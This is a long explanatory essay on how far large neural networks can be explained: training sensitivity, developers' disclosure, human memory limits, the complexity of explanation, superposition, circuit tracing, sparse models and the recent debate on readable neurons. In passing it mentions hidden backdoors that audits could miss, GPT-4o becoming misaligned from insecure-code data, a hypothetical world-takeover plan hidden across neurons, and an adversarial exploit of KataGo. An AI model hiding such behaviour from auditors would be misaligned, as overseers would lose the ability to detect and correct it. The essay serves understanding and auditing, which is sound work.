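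Training can involve feedback and still be predictable. In the regression with one example, each step depends on the current prediction, but we could work out the final weights on paper because 2w₁ − w₂ never changes. Realistic networks are nonlinear, and researchers rarely find such a simple shortcut for them.

Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity with a rule that biologists have used to model how a population changes from one generation to the next:

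xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Anyone who can multiply can understand this rule, but few people could have guessed its results without doing the calculation. After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 gives 0.530, and a starting value of 0.52 gives 0.996. Lillicrap and Kording are right that we understand the code of a learning algorithm, in the sense that we understand this formula. A person can have that kind of understanding and still lack what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, which is the ability to anticipate the main features of a result without calculating it exactly, and to control them.

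It is still unclear how much of the second kind is possible. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible, because a learning algorithm that did not respond to its data or to its own progress would not learn. Biderman and colleagues reply to similar doubts that scientists make good predictions about random processes in thermodynamics and genetics, though usually about averages rather than single molecules or offspring. The two positions are compatible, since Stein and Raidl also suggest looking for coarser descriptions. Reliable forecasts of a model's final loss are one example. A coarse description may show that language models generally learn common pairs of words before common triples, but not which of two seeds will produce the model that ignores word order.

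For a small model, the remedy is to train it many times. A bank could retrain its credit model with fifty seeds and see which flaws recur. This is seldom possible for large language models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies which give outsiders some access to a model rarely include checkpoints, and even more rarely include multiple training runs. With only one run, a researcher can't tell whether a structure in the weights is typical of that training method or an accident of the seed.

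## Why a complete account of a large model is hard to reach

Besides checkpoints, most AI companies withhold their training data, and many withhold the weights. More openness would help, but it wouldn't be enough for a complete account, because people can keep very little in mind at once, large models have learned an enormous amount, and some questions about them may take too long for any computer to answer.

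### What developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities score AI companies on whether they publish 100 pieces of information about their flagship models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), covers 13 companies, which scored 41 out of 100 on average. Training data was among the weakest areas. A company can earn five points for describing its data: the size, languages and subject areas, whether any third party has access, and whether someone else could replicate the dataset from the description. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, earned none of these points.

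Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their models but disclose little about their training data. Each earned only one of the five points, for the size of the dataset. A researcher could study every neuron of DeepSeek's model and still be unable to look up which documents it was trained on. Companies often don't disclose the learning algorithm either. Only about half described the stages of training and their objectives, and only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train the model. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

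The average score in 2024 was 58, but 55 of the 100 indicators are new and several others are stricter, so the fall may be due more to changes in the test than to changes at the companies. The assessment covers models that were current in May 2025, and disclosure may have changed since.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose little about their data because of copyright lawsuits, and little about their computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage. Companies can still be open despite these pressures, as IBM was when it earned every available point for data and training. But IBM estimated that its eight-billion-weight model cost about $10 million to build, and a company that has spent far more on a far larger model has more to lose by publishing its methods.

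The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers must fill in a form available with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which describes it as a "common minimal baseline". They must report the types of data, the main public datasets, and whether they used licensed, synthetic or user data. For web data, they list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies may list fewer. They give the total amount of text only as a range, and the middle range runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens.

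A newspaper can use a summary like this to find out whether a company collected articles from its website, but the summary is much less useful for explaining a model's behaviour. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned would probably be covered only by a general category, and the form doesn't require the random seed or the order of the documents. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in late August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published even the required summary.

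Olmo 3, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, is an example of fuller disclosure. (The transparency index omits it because the index covers only companies.) The institute published the weights, the training data, the code and checkpoints from every stage of training, for models with up to 32 billion weights trained on about six trillion tokens. Such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the information about data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, although it also describes a Swiss national model whose developers released everything.

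Better interpretability tools can't do much about missing access to training data. They might help researchers infer from the weights roughly what kind of text a model was trained on, but they can't recover the documents, so outsiders will get the data only if companies release it or legislators require them to. OpenAI's own researchers can consult OpenAI's data, and anyone can consult the data for Olmo 3, but nobody has produced a complete account of either developer's models. Experiments on training are also expensive, even with full access. Olmo 3's developers estimated that building their largest reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Repeating that with fifty random seeds would cost nearly $140 million.

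### What one person can hold in mind

Someone with full access to a model still has to understand what they find. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested how well people can do this with very small models. They showed participants flats in New York and a linear model that predicted the prices, using two input features for some participants and eight for others. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the inputs and the predictions. The models were functionally identical, so any difference in the results came from how the researchers presented the models.

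After some practice, the participants guessed what the model would predict for new flats. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see a model with two features guessed most accurately. People who saw all eight weights guessed less accurately, even though they had more information about their model. Three further experiments, with 750, 1,000 and 800 people, varied the prices and the measure of how much people relied on the model.

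Some of the flats were unusual, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's predictions for them were badly wrong. Participants who could see the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting these mistakes than those who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the weights overloaded participants with information, leaving them less attention for the flat.

The participants were members of the public making quick estimates, whereas a statistician with a calculator could work out an exact prediction from eight weights. The experiments therefore show how little of a model people can simulate at a glance, which is a stricter test than Lipton's "reasonable time". They still support Honegger's guess that the limit is around two variables.

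Research on working memory, which holds information while a person is using it, gives similar figures. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that the capacity is closer to four when people can't rehearse or group the items. Halford, Baker and colleagues tested something closer to reading a model in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005). They asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on the others, as when an extra room raises the price of a flat only if the flat is large and in the city centre. People became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance.

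A single neuron in a large language model can have thousands of inputs, so nobody will ever simulate the model in their head, whatever tools they have. But people routinely understand things that exceed their working memory by writing them down and grouping details into larger units. Engineers design airliners this way, although no engineer knows every part. Grouping also lets someone who knows the broadcaster remember the letters BBC as one item instead of three. Similarly, a researcher who knows what an induction head does can think of it as one thing and temporarily ignore its thousands of weights.

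The method depends on parts that affect one another in few and predictable ways. An aircraft engineer, for example, can think about the landing gear without thinking about the seats. If every component of a network changed what all the others did, grouping them would only hide the difficulty. Tools that find better parts, such as the parameter decomposition described earlier, could therefore get around the limits of memory for some models. How much they can help with large models depends on what those models have learned.

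### How much there is to describe

Lillicrap and Kording compare two games to explain why some skills may have no short description. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. Players have written helpful instruction books for centuries, but a reader who has mastered them is still far from perfect play. In their account, the useful rules of Go have a long tail, so a player who has learned the most important ones could still improve a great deal by learning the rest, which seem endless.

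They also point to the vast number of possible games of Go, but this argument is weaker. In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With large enough heaps, Nim has more possible games than Go. One strategy still covers them all. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leaves an even number of 1s in every column. A game is hard to describe when it has few patterns, however many positions it has. Nobody has found a short strategy for Go, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

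The long tail is easier to see in knowledge of the world, which Lillicrap and Kording illustrate with balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so a model has to learn each separately, and a complete description of the model would have to include them all. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas facts about balloons and tax law are not.

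Experiments give rough figures for how much information a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, trained language models on invented biographies and measured how much of the information the models could reproduce. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about half as much when each had appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences, which contain no patterns and so can only be memorised. Their models stored about 3.6 bits per weight.

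Applied to a model with a trillion weights, the lower figure gives

10¹² weights × 2 bits = 2 × 10¹² bits = 250 gigabytes

As plain text, 250 gigabytes would be about 42 billion words, assuming one byte per character and six characters per word including the space. Reading it nonstop at 250 words a minute would take about 317 years. At 3.6 bits per weight, the total would be 450 gigabytes, which would take about 570 years to read.

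The calculation assumes that what holds for small models holds for very large ones. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion weights, less than a six-hundredth of a trillion. The calculation also assumes that training fills the available capacity, which it may not. In one respect the estimate is too low, because a byte can hold eight bits of information, but Claude Shannon estimated that English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one. Two trillion bits written out in ordinary prose would take about eight times as long to read, or around 2,500 years.

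A good description of a model can be much shorter than the model's capacity. At 2 bits per weight, the network that adds modulo 113 could store about 50 kilobytes, but its method fits into a few lines of trigonometry. A large language model probably contains both compact procedures and separate facts, in proportions that nobody knows. The 250 gigabytes are best read as an indication of how long a full inventory could be if the model has mostly learned separate facts.

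### Whether the detail matters

The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but an explanation that a person can grasp has to fit into about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, or a billionth of a terabyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue from this mismatch that researchers should stop expecting a full mechanistic account. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, they write, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far simpler, and it would be puzzling that they had needed such a large one. They quote a similar remark from 2018 by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

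They also argue that much of a model's complexity exists to deal with unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. An explanation that keeps only the main patterns leaves out those cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The imaginary loan model's rule about branch 99 is an example.

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which scientists study without tracing every molecule or neuron. They recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Researchers have used it to make models more honest or harder to manipulate. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of the alternatives. Controlling a model this way doesn't give a complete account of it, and Hendrycks and Hiscott don't claim that it does.

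The argument is convincing against an explanation that is both complete and short enough to fit in a paragraph, but few researchers need an explanation to be both. The short description of the handwritten film-review network was informative even though it couldn't list all the word patterns. Lillicrap and Kording themselves accept that descriptions that lose detail can be useful, for example for predicting eye movements.

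*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The trained program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mainly because KataGo misjudges large circular groups of stones. Strong human players have since learned to exploit the same mistake. KataGo's overall strategy still has no known short description, but this weakness can be described in one sentence and is very useful to an opponent.

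No one can know which details are safe to omit without first looking at them. KataGo's blind spot, for example, was an unusual case that several years of ordinary play had not brought to general attention. This is a reason to want the full inventory, even if no person ever reads it.

Machines could store a complete account of a large model, and people could search it without reading it all, as they do with Wikipedia. The account might record what each part of the model does, with the evidence, so that an auditor could find every part that responds to branch numbers. Software could also compare the March and April versions of a model and list what had changed. Lillicrap and Kording raise the possibility that future AI systems will understand networks that people never can.

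This works only if the model consists of parts that can be described, which Hendrycks and Hiscott regard as an unproven assumption. The auditor also has to trust the descriptions, but Opus 5.5 got the class names wrong in Ahmed's experiment, and people can't check millions of entries by hand. Automated tests could help. If a part is described as mattering only for French text, software can remove it and see whether the model's English gets worse. Better tools could make the amount of detail manageable but not small, and someone who relies on them will know how to find things out about the model but won't know most of them.

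### The cost of finding an explanation

Even if a machine can store a complete account, it first has to compute it. In complexity theory, a problem counts as tractable if the work needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For NP-complete problems, nobody has found a method that achieves this in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Many of these problems involve finding the right combination among a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Thirty yes-or-no features have about a billion combinations, and sixty have about a billion billion.

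In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used computational complexity theory to compare models with yes-or-no features and outputs. They asked, for example, how few of an applicant's answers would have to change to reverse a model's decision. This problem is tractable for linear models and decision trees but NP-complete for neural networks, which fits the common view that networks are harder to interpret.

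Another question is which smallest set of the applicant's answers guarantees the decision, whatever the other answers are. Finding that set is tractable for linear models, NP-complete for trees and harder still for networks. The path through a tree always gives a set that guarantees the decision, but a smaller one may exist, and finding the smallest can take a very long search. So even in this formal sense, whether a tree is easier to explain than a linear model depends on the question.

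Those questions are local. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) added a global version, which is to find the smallest set of features that determines the model's output for every possible input. The table compares the local and global versions.

| Model | Smallest set that guarantees one prediction | Smallest set that determines all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tractable | Intractable (coNP-complete) |
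| Decision tree | Intractable (NP-complete) | Tractable |
| Neural network | Intractable, one level higher (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) | Intractable (coNP-complete) |

(The entries marked intractable assume, as most computer scientists do, that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. A coNP-complete problem is the mirror image of an NP-complete one, in that a single counterexample settles it but finding one may take a very long search.)

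A small points system shows why the global question is harder than the local one for linear models. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant scores at least 100 points. Answering yes to five of the questions earns 15, 24, 36, 48 and 60 points, and answering yes to a sixth earns 1 point. The local question is easy for an applicant who answered yes to everything. The two largest items total 108 points, so those two answers guarantee approval, and no single answer is enough.

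The global question is whether the bank could drop the sixth question without changing any decision. The sixth question is worth one point, so it matters only if the other five answers can add up to exactly 99. Checking this requires searching the combinations of answers. The sixth question does matter, because 15 + 24 + 60 = 99. But a small change in another question's weight could reverse that. If the first question were worth 12 points instead of 15, all five values would be multiples of 12, so no combination could add up to 99 and the sixth question would never affect a decision.

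For trees and networks, the global question is instead easier than the local one, for a reason that Bassan and colleagues prove. The smallest set of features that determines all predictions is unique, because it consists of exactly those features that make a difference for at least one input. An analyst can therefore test the features one by one. For a single prediction, many sets of feature values may guarantee the result, and she has to look for the smallest. Testing one feature is quick in a tree, but in a network it can mean searching through all possible inputs, so the global question is still intractable for networks.

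A list of the features that a model ever uses answers only a limited global question, because it doesn't show how the model uses them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied problems such as finding the smallest circuit inside a network that gives the same output as the whole network. This is intractable even for one input. A researcher can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but to check it on all inputs she has to rule out every possible exception, so here a global account is harder to verify than a local one. Many of these problems remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough, or if the network has only a few layers.

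Adolfi and colleagues also found that some more modest questions are tractable. For example, a researcher can quickly find a circuit that works for a given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, although the circuit may be far larger than necessary.

All these proofs concern the worst case. They show that no method is fast for every model of a given type, but they don't show how hard it is to analyze the models people actually train. In the points system, for example, the values are small whole numbers, so a computer can go through the questions one at a time and keep a list of the totals below 100 that are reachable so far. The list never has more than 100 entries, so the search would be almost instant even with a thousand questions. The problem becomes hard only when the values are enormous numbers, which no bank would use. Similarly, programs for solving a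 type of logic puzzle known to be NP-complete regularly solve industrial problems with millions of variables, because those problems have structure that the programs can exploit.

Training may give networks such structure too, as it did with the addition network. But nobody has shown that large language models are generally easy cases, and the unexplained deviations that spoiled Gross and colleagues' proofs suggest that some of these models' structure may not be convenient. Faster computers would make little difference in the hard cases. If the work doubles with each added feature, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more feature in the same time.

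Better search methods could therefore remove this obstacle for many models, but not all. A researcher who finds a small circuit with a fast but imperfect method can test it on a million inputs and learn a good deal, but she won't know whether it is the smallest or whether it works on the inputs she didn't try. That may be acceptable if the network was trained in the ordinary way. If someone has hidden a behaviour in it, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the worst case becomes a real possibility, because that person can choose it.

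## How much of large models has been explained so far

Estimates of how much of a large language model researchers understand range from most of its neurons to less than 0.01% of its inner workings. They differ so much partly because they measure different things. Coverage is the share of a model's parts that have a description. Prediction is the share of its behaviour that a person could work out from those descriptions. Assurance is justified confidence that the descriptions leave out nothing important.

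High coverage doesn't guarantee good prediction. Suppose every part of a model has a description, each description is right 95% of the time, and an answer depends on 20 parts. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the descriptions predict the model's answer correctly only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Assurance is even harder, because 98% coverage of a model with a million neurons leaves 20,000 without a description, and the loan model's rule about branch 99 might need only one of them. The rule could also be in a neuron that has a description, if whoever described the neuron had seen only applications from branches 1 to 40.

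### Neurons with more than one meaning

Neurons are the obvious parts of a model to describe, and early work on image classifiers was encouraging. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* gives the example of a circuit that recognises a car by combining detectors for windows, a car body and wheels. But one neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated meanings.

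The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. If the two activations are the coordinates of a point, the concepts can be five directions from the centre, 72° apart. Say that "dog" is at 0°, "apple" at 72° and "heart" at 144°. The network reads a concept by measuring how far the point lies in that concept's direction. When only "dog" is active, the readings are

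dog: 1

apple: cos 72° = 0.31

heart: cos 144° = −0.81

A later neuron that ignores readings below 0.5 gets the right answer. When "dog" and "heart" are active together, the readings become

dog: 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

apple: 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62

heart: −0.81 + 1 = 0.19

The network now detects an apple and misses the other two. Superposition is therefore useful only if the concepts rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, since one of these two neurons helps represent all five concepts and the other helps represent four.

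The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier try to recover the separate concepts by writing the network's activations, x, as

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Each d is the direction of a learned feature, and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero for almost all features on any given text. The remainder, e, is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes how Anthropic applied the method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in one layer's activations, leaving up to 35% in the remainder. Such losses also affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI found in the same year that when GPT-4 ran on an autoencoder's version of its activations, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

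Individual features can nevertheless have a clear effect. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* recalls that when Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought the bridge into its answers even when it was irrelevant. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, enthusiasm for this approach had faded by 2025. Different teams found different features in the same model. A feature that seemed to stand for God might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no logical connection to God. For practical purposes such as lie detection, the features generally did no better than simpler methods.

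### From one prompt to the whole network

Even a perfect list of features would not explain how a model gets from one to the next. Anthropic's circuit tracing, which it published in March 2025, addresses this for one prompt at a time. It relies on a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a calculation instead of rewriting its result. The transcoder takes what enters the network's layers of neurons and uses a small number of active features to predict what those layers will put out. The result is a graph whose nodes are the features active on the prompt. An arrow between two features shows how much one contributed to the other, roughly

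contribution = activation of the source × how steeply the target rises with it

In TIME's example, the researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a second line ending in "rabbit". The trace showed that words rhyming with "grab it" were active at the break between the lines, before Claude had written any of the second one. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme when it reached the last word.

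A graph like this explains only one completion, and often fails to do that. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, so they make the method look better than it is. In the companion methods paper, a research model whose neurons were replaced with the transcoder's features chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. The researchers therefore add a correction to each graph for the transcoder's errors on that prompt.

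It would be natural to join many such graphs into one map that holds for every input. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, attempted this for vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images. A transcoder's weights stay fixed once its training is over, so the strength of the connection between two features can come straight from them. It is the overlap between what one feature writes and what the other reads:

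w = (what the source writes) · (what the target reads)

All features write to and read from the same set of numbers, so two features can have a large overlap even if they are never active on the same image. In that case, the connection between them does nothing. The researchers therefore multiply each weight by the share of cases in which both features are active. A connection of strength 5 between features that coincide once in a thousand cases then counts for 0.005, while a connection of strength 1 between features that coincide in a fifth of cases counts for 0.2.

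They tested the map on 50 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, they replaced ten features with their average values and measured the model's accuracy.

| Features neutralised | CLIP | DINO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Ten at random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Ten with the largest raw weights | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Ten chosen by co-occurrence alone | 50% | 72% | 62% |
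| Ten with the largest adjusted weights | 22% | 62% | 44% |

The adjusted weights identified the important features best in all three models, so the map reflects something about how they work, but it is far from complete. DINO kept most of its accuracy without the ten features that the map ranked highest. The transcoder also approximates only the layers of neurons, so the map leaves out how attention combines different parts of an image.

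The adjustment makes the map depend on the collection of images used to measure co-occurrence, although Chen, Li and Peng call the map input-invariant. A different collection would produce a different map. A connection that matters only for a rare trigger would get a weight close to zero. Without the adjustment, the map would show that connection at full strength, but it would be hidden among a great many that do nothing.

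The map is also enormous. The transcoder has 6,144 features for each layer, which allows about 2.5 billion connections between features in different layers of a twelve-layer network. The researchers describe the full circuit as "too complex for humans to interpret" and use software to search it for shortcuts, such as a bird classifier's reliance on the background. To produce a readable circuit, they start from the features that respond most to images of one class and follow the strongest connections backwards. The readable circuit is therefore, once again, an explanation for a chosen set of inputs.

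### Networks with few connections

Another way to get readable parts is to train the model differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all weights had to be zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code, are small enough to draw.

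In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights in a weight-sparse transformer have a describable use across all the model's training text. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short programs to describe those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

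To test a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied, then removed it only where the description applied. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the description recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.009, 10% of the effect lies outside the description. A weight passed if its description recovered at least 75% of the effect and left at most 25% outside. The description also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because one that applied everywhere would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

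The test covered only the nonzero weights of two sparse models and two ordinary (dense) ones. The strictest column counts descriptions that held up reliably over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
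| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31% of weights in the sparse models have a single short description, but this range doesn't match any column of the detailed results. The more cautious figures are 15.0% and 9.6%. The difference between sparse and dense models is more reliable than any one percentage, because it held under changes to the pass mark and to the language model that wrote the descriptions, although the choice of that model alone could move the rates by about 30 percentage points.

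Coverage also depends heavily on what one counts. About 99% of the weights in the code model are zero, and these are easy to explain because they do nothing. Including them would put coverage at more than 99%, even though 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that their descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most of the descriptions are tests for a single word or word fragment. One neuron that responds to numbers had nine incoming weights, some for single-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers, so even a label as simple as "detects digits" had left out detail. Their method can't express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person", so it may have missed weights that have a clear use.

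Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. Companies are unlikely to build their main products this way. Jacob Drori, who trained the sparse model on simple stories, has also warned that the circuits researchers extract from such models may be readable but misrepresent what the models do.

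### The claim that ordinary neurons are readable

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that dense models hardly need untangling. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. Cammarata helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and was worth $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

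His best example is the cat-and-car neuron. When he looked again at the images that activate it, he saw that they share a V shape, like the outline of a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Of the two descriptions, only "V shape" predicts these extra cases. A revision of 30 October made the claim more modest. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the essay now says that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

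The 2020 paper also presented a circuit in which a car feature spread into a set of dog neurons, as expected under superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses this combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another such circuit. He blames the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1 on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. When he retrained the model with ordinary improvements, at the same size and on the same data, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

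Instead of superposition, he proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well have called its meanings unrelated.

In the essay's most quoted figure, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In models of this type, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and these two sides are its poles. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the information passing through the network. An activation of 2 adds 2w, and an activation of −2 subtracts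 2w, which can have an entirely different meaning.

The 90% figure applies to the poles of neurons, not to whole neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, or two in total. Cammarata himself warns against reading much into the number. It depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

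News reports often contrasted the 90% with a 2023 OpenAI project, also Cammarata's, that found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz rightly objects in his newsletter, thezvi, that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the earlier project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. When Cammarata returned to that model with better tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The increase from 1.7% to 70% for the same model is still huge, though changes in the tools and in the standard for success both contributed to it.

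Cammarata's essay claims that a whole model may be easier to understand than a part of it. He compares interpretability to a crossword, where every answer limits the possibilities for the others. He thinks it is a mistake to search a model for "deception" before knowing what its neurons do, because the model may divide the subject up differently. However, each square in a crossword has exactly one right letter, while two explanations can fit every test of a mechanism equally well, as the network with two neurons showed. Cammarata hopes that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, but he labels this highly speculative.

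### Replies and further tests

IBTimes UK quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as calling the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is a serious objection because the figure depends on judgements about what belongs together, and a broad enough description can cover almost anything.

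Nanda also doubts that descriptions of neurons can provide assurance. In an example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The description "pointed objects" would be correct but would not reveal the plan. There are far too many combinations of neurons to check for such plans.

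*Media Monitor* (2026), in a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports two harsher reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure need not contradict Cammarata's, just as a librarian can have catalogued nine books in ten and read almost none of them. But such a precise figure would need a definition of "understand" at least as careful as the one critics demand of Cammarata. Cammarata has since said that some readers took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

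The technical paper he had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one behind the 90% figure, so their results bear on the general claim but don't check that figure. They grouped each neuron's activations into modes according to which earlier parts of the network cause them and how later parts use them. Most neurons had a single mode or one dominant mode. Others had several, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

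The paper tests prediction as well as coverage. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that explaining the strong activations would explain most of what the neurons do for ordinary text. But the 2.9% is an average, so the model could still do much worse on a small share of the text.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron under study, and another model used the descriptions to predict when the neurons would fire. It distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This task is easier than predicting a neuron's behaviour as the studied model processes text. If a neuron fires rarely, even a 5% error rate would produce far more false alarms than correct detections. The same problem arises in the search for rare backdoors.

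In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. They tested neurons one at a time, however, and errors might accumulate quickly in a model that ran entirely on such simulations. Perhaps their best evidence is that they used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text. They could hardly have done this with descriptions that only summarised examples from that text.

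Independent support came from Anthropic two weeks later. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 adds the word "John" whether the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An older automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, but its contribution is the same each time.

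Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one role, since a neuron could add one concept in one case and use its other pole for something else in another. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. A person can therefore interpret each of these neurons and still need a long list of them to explain how the model gets one fact right.

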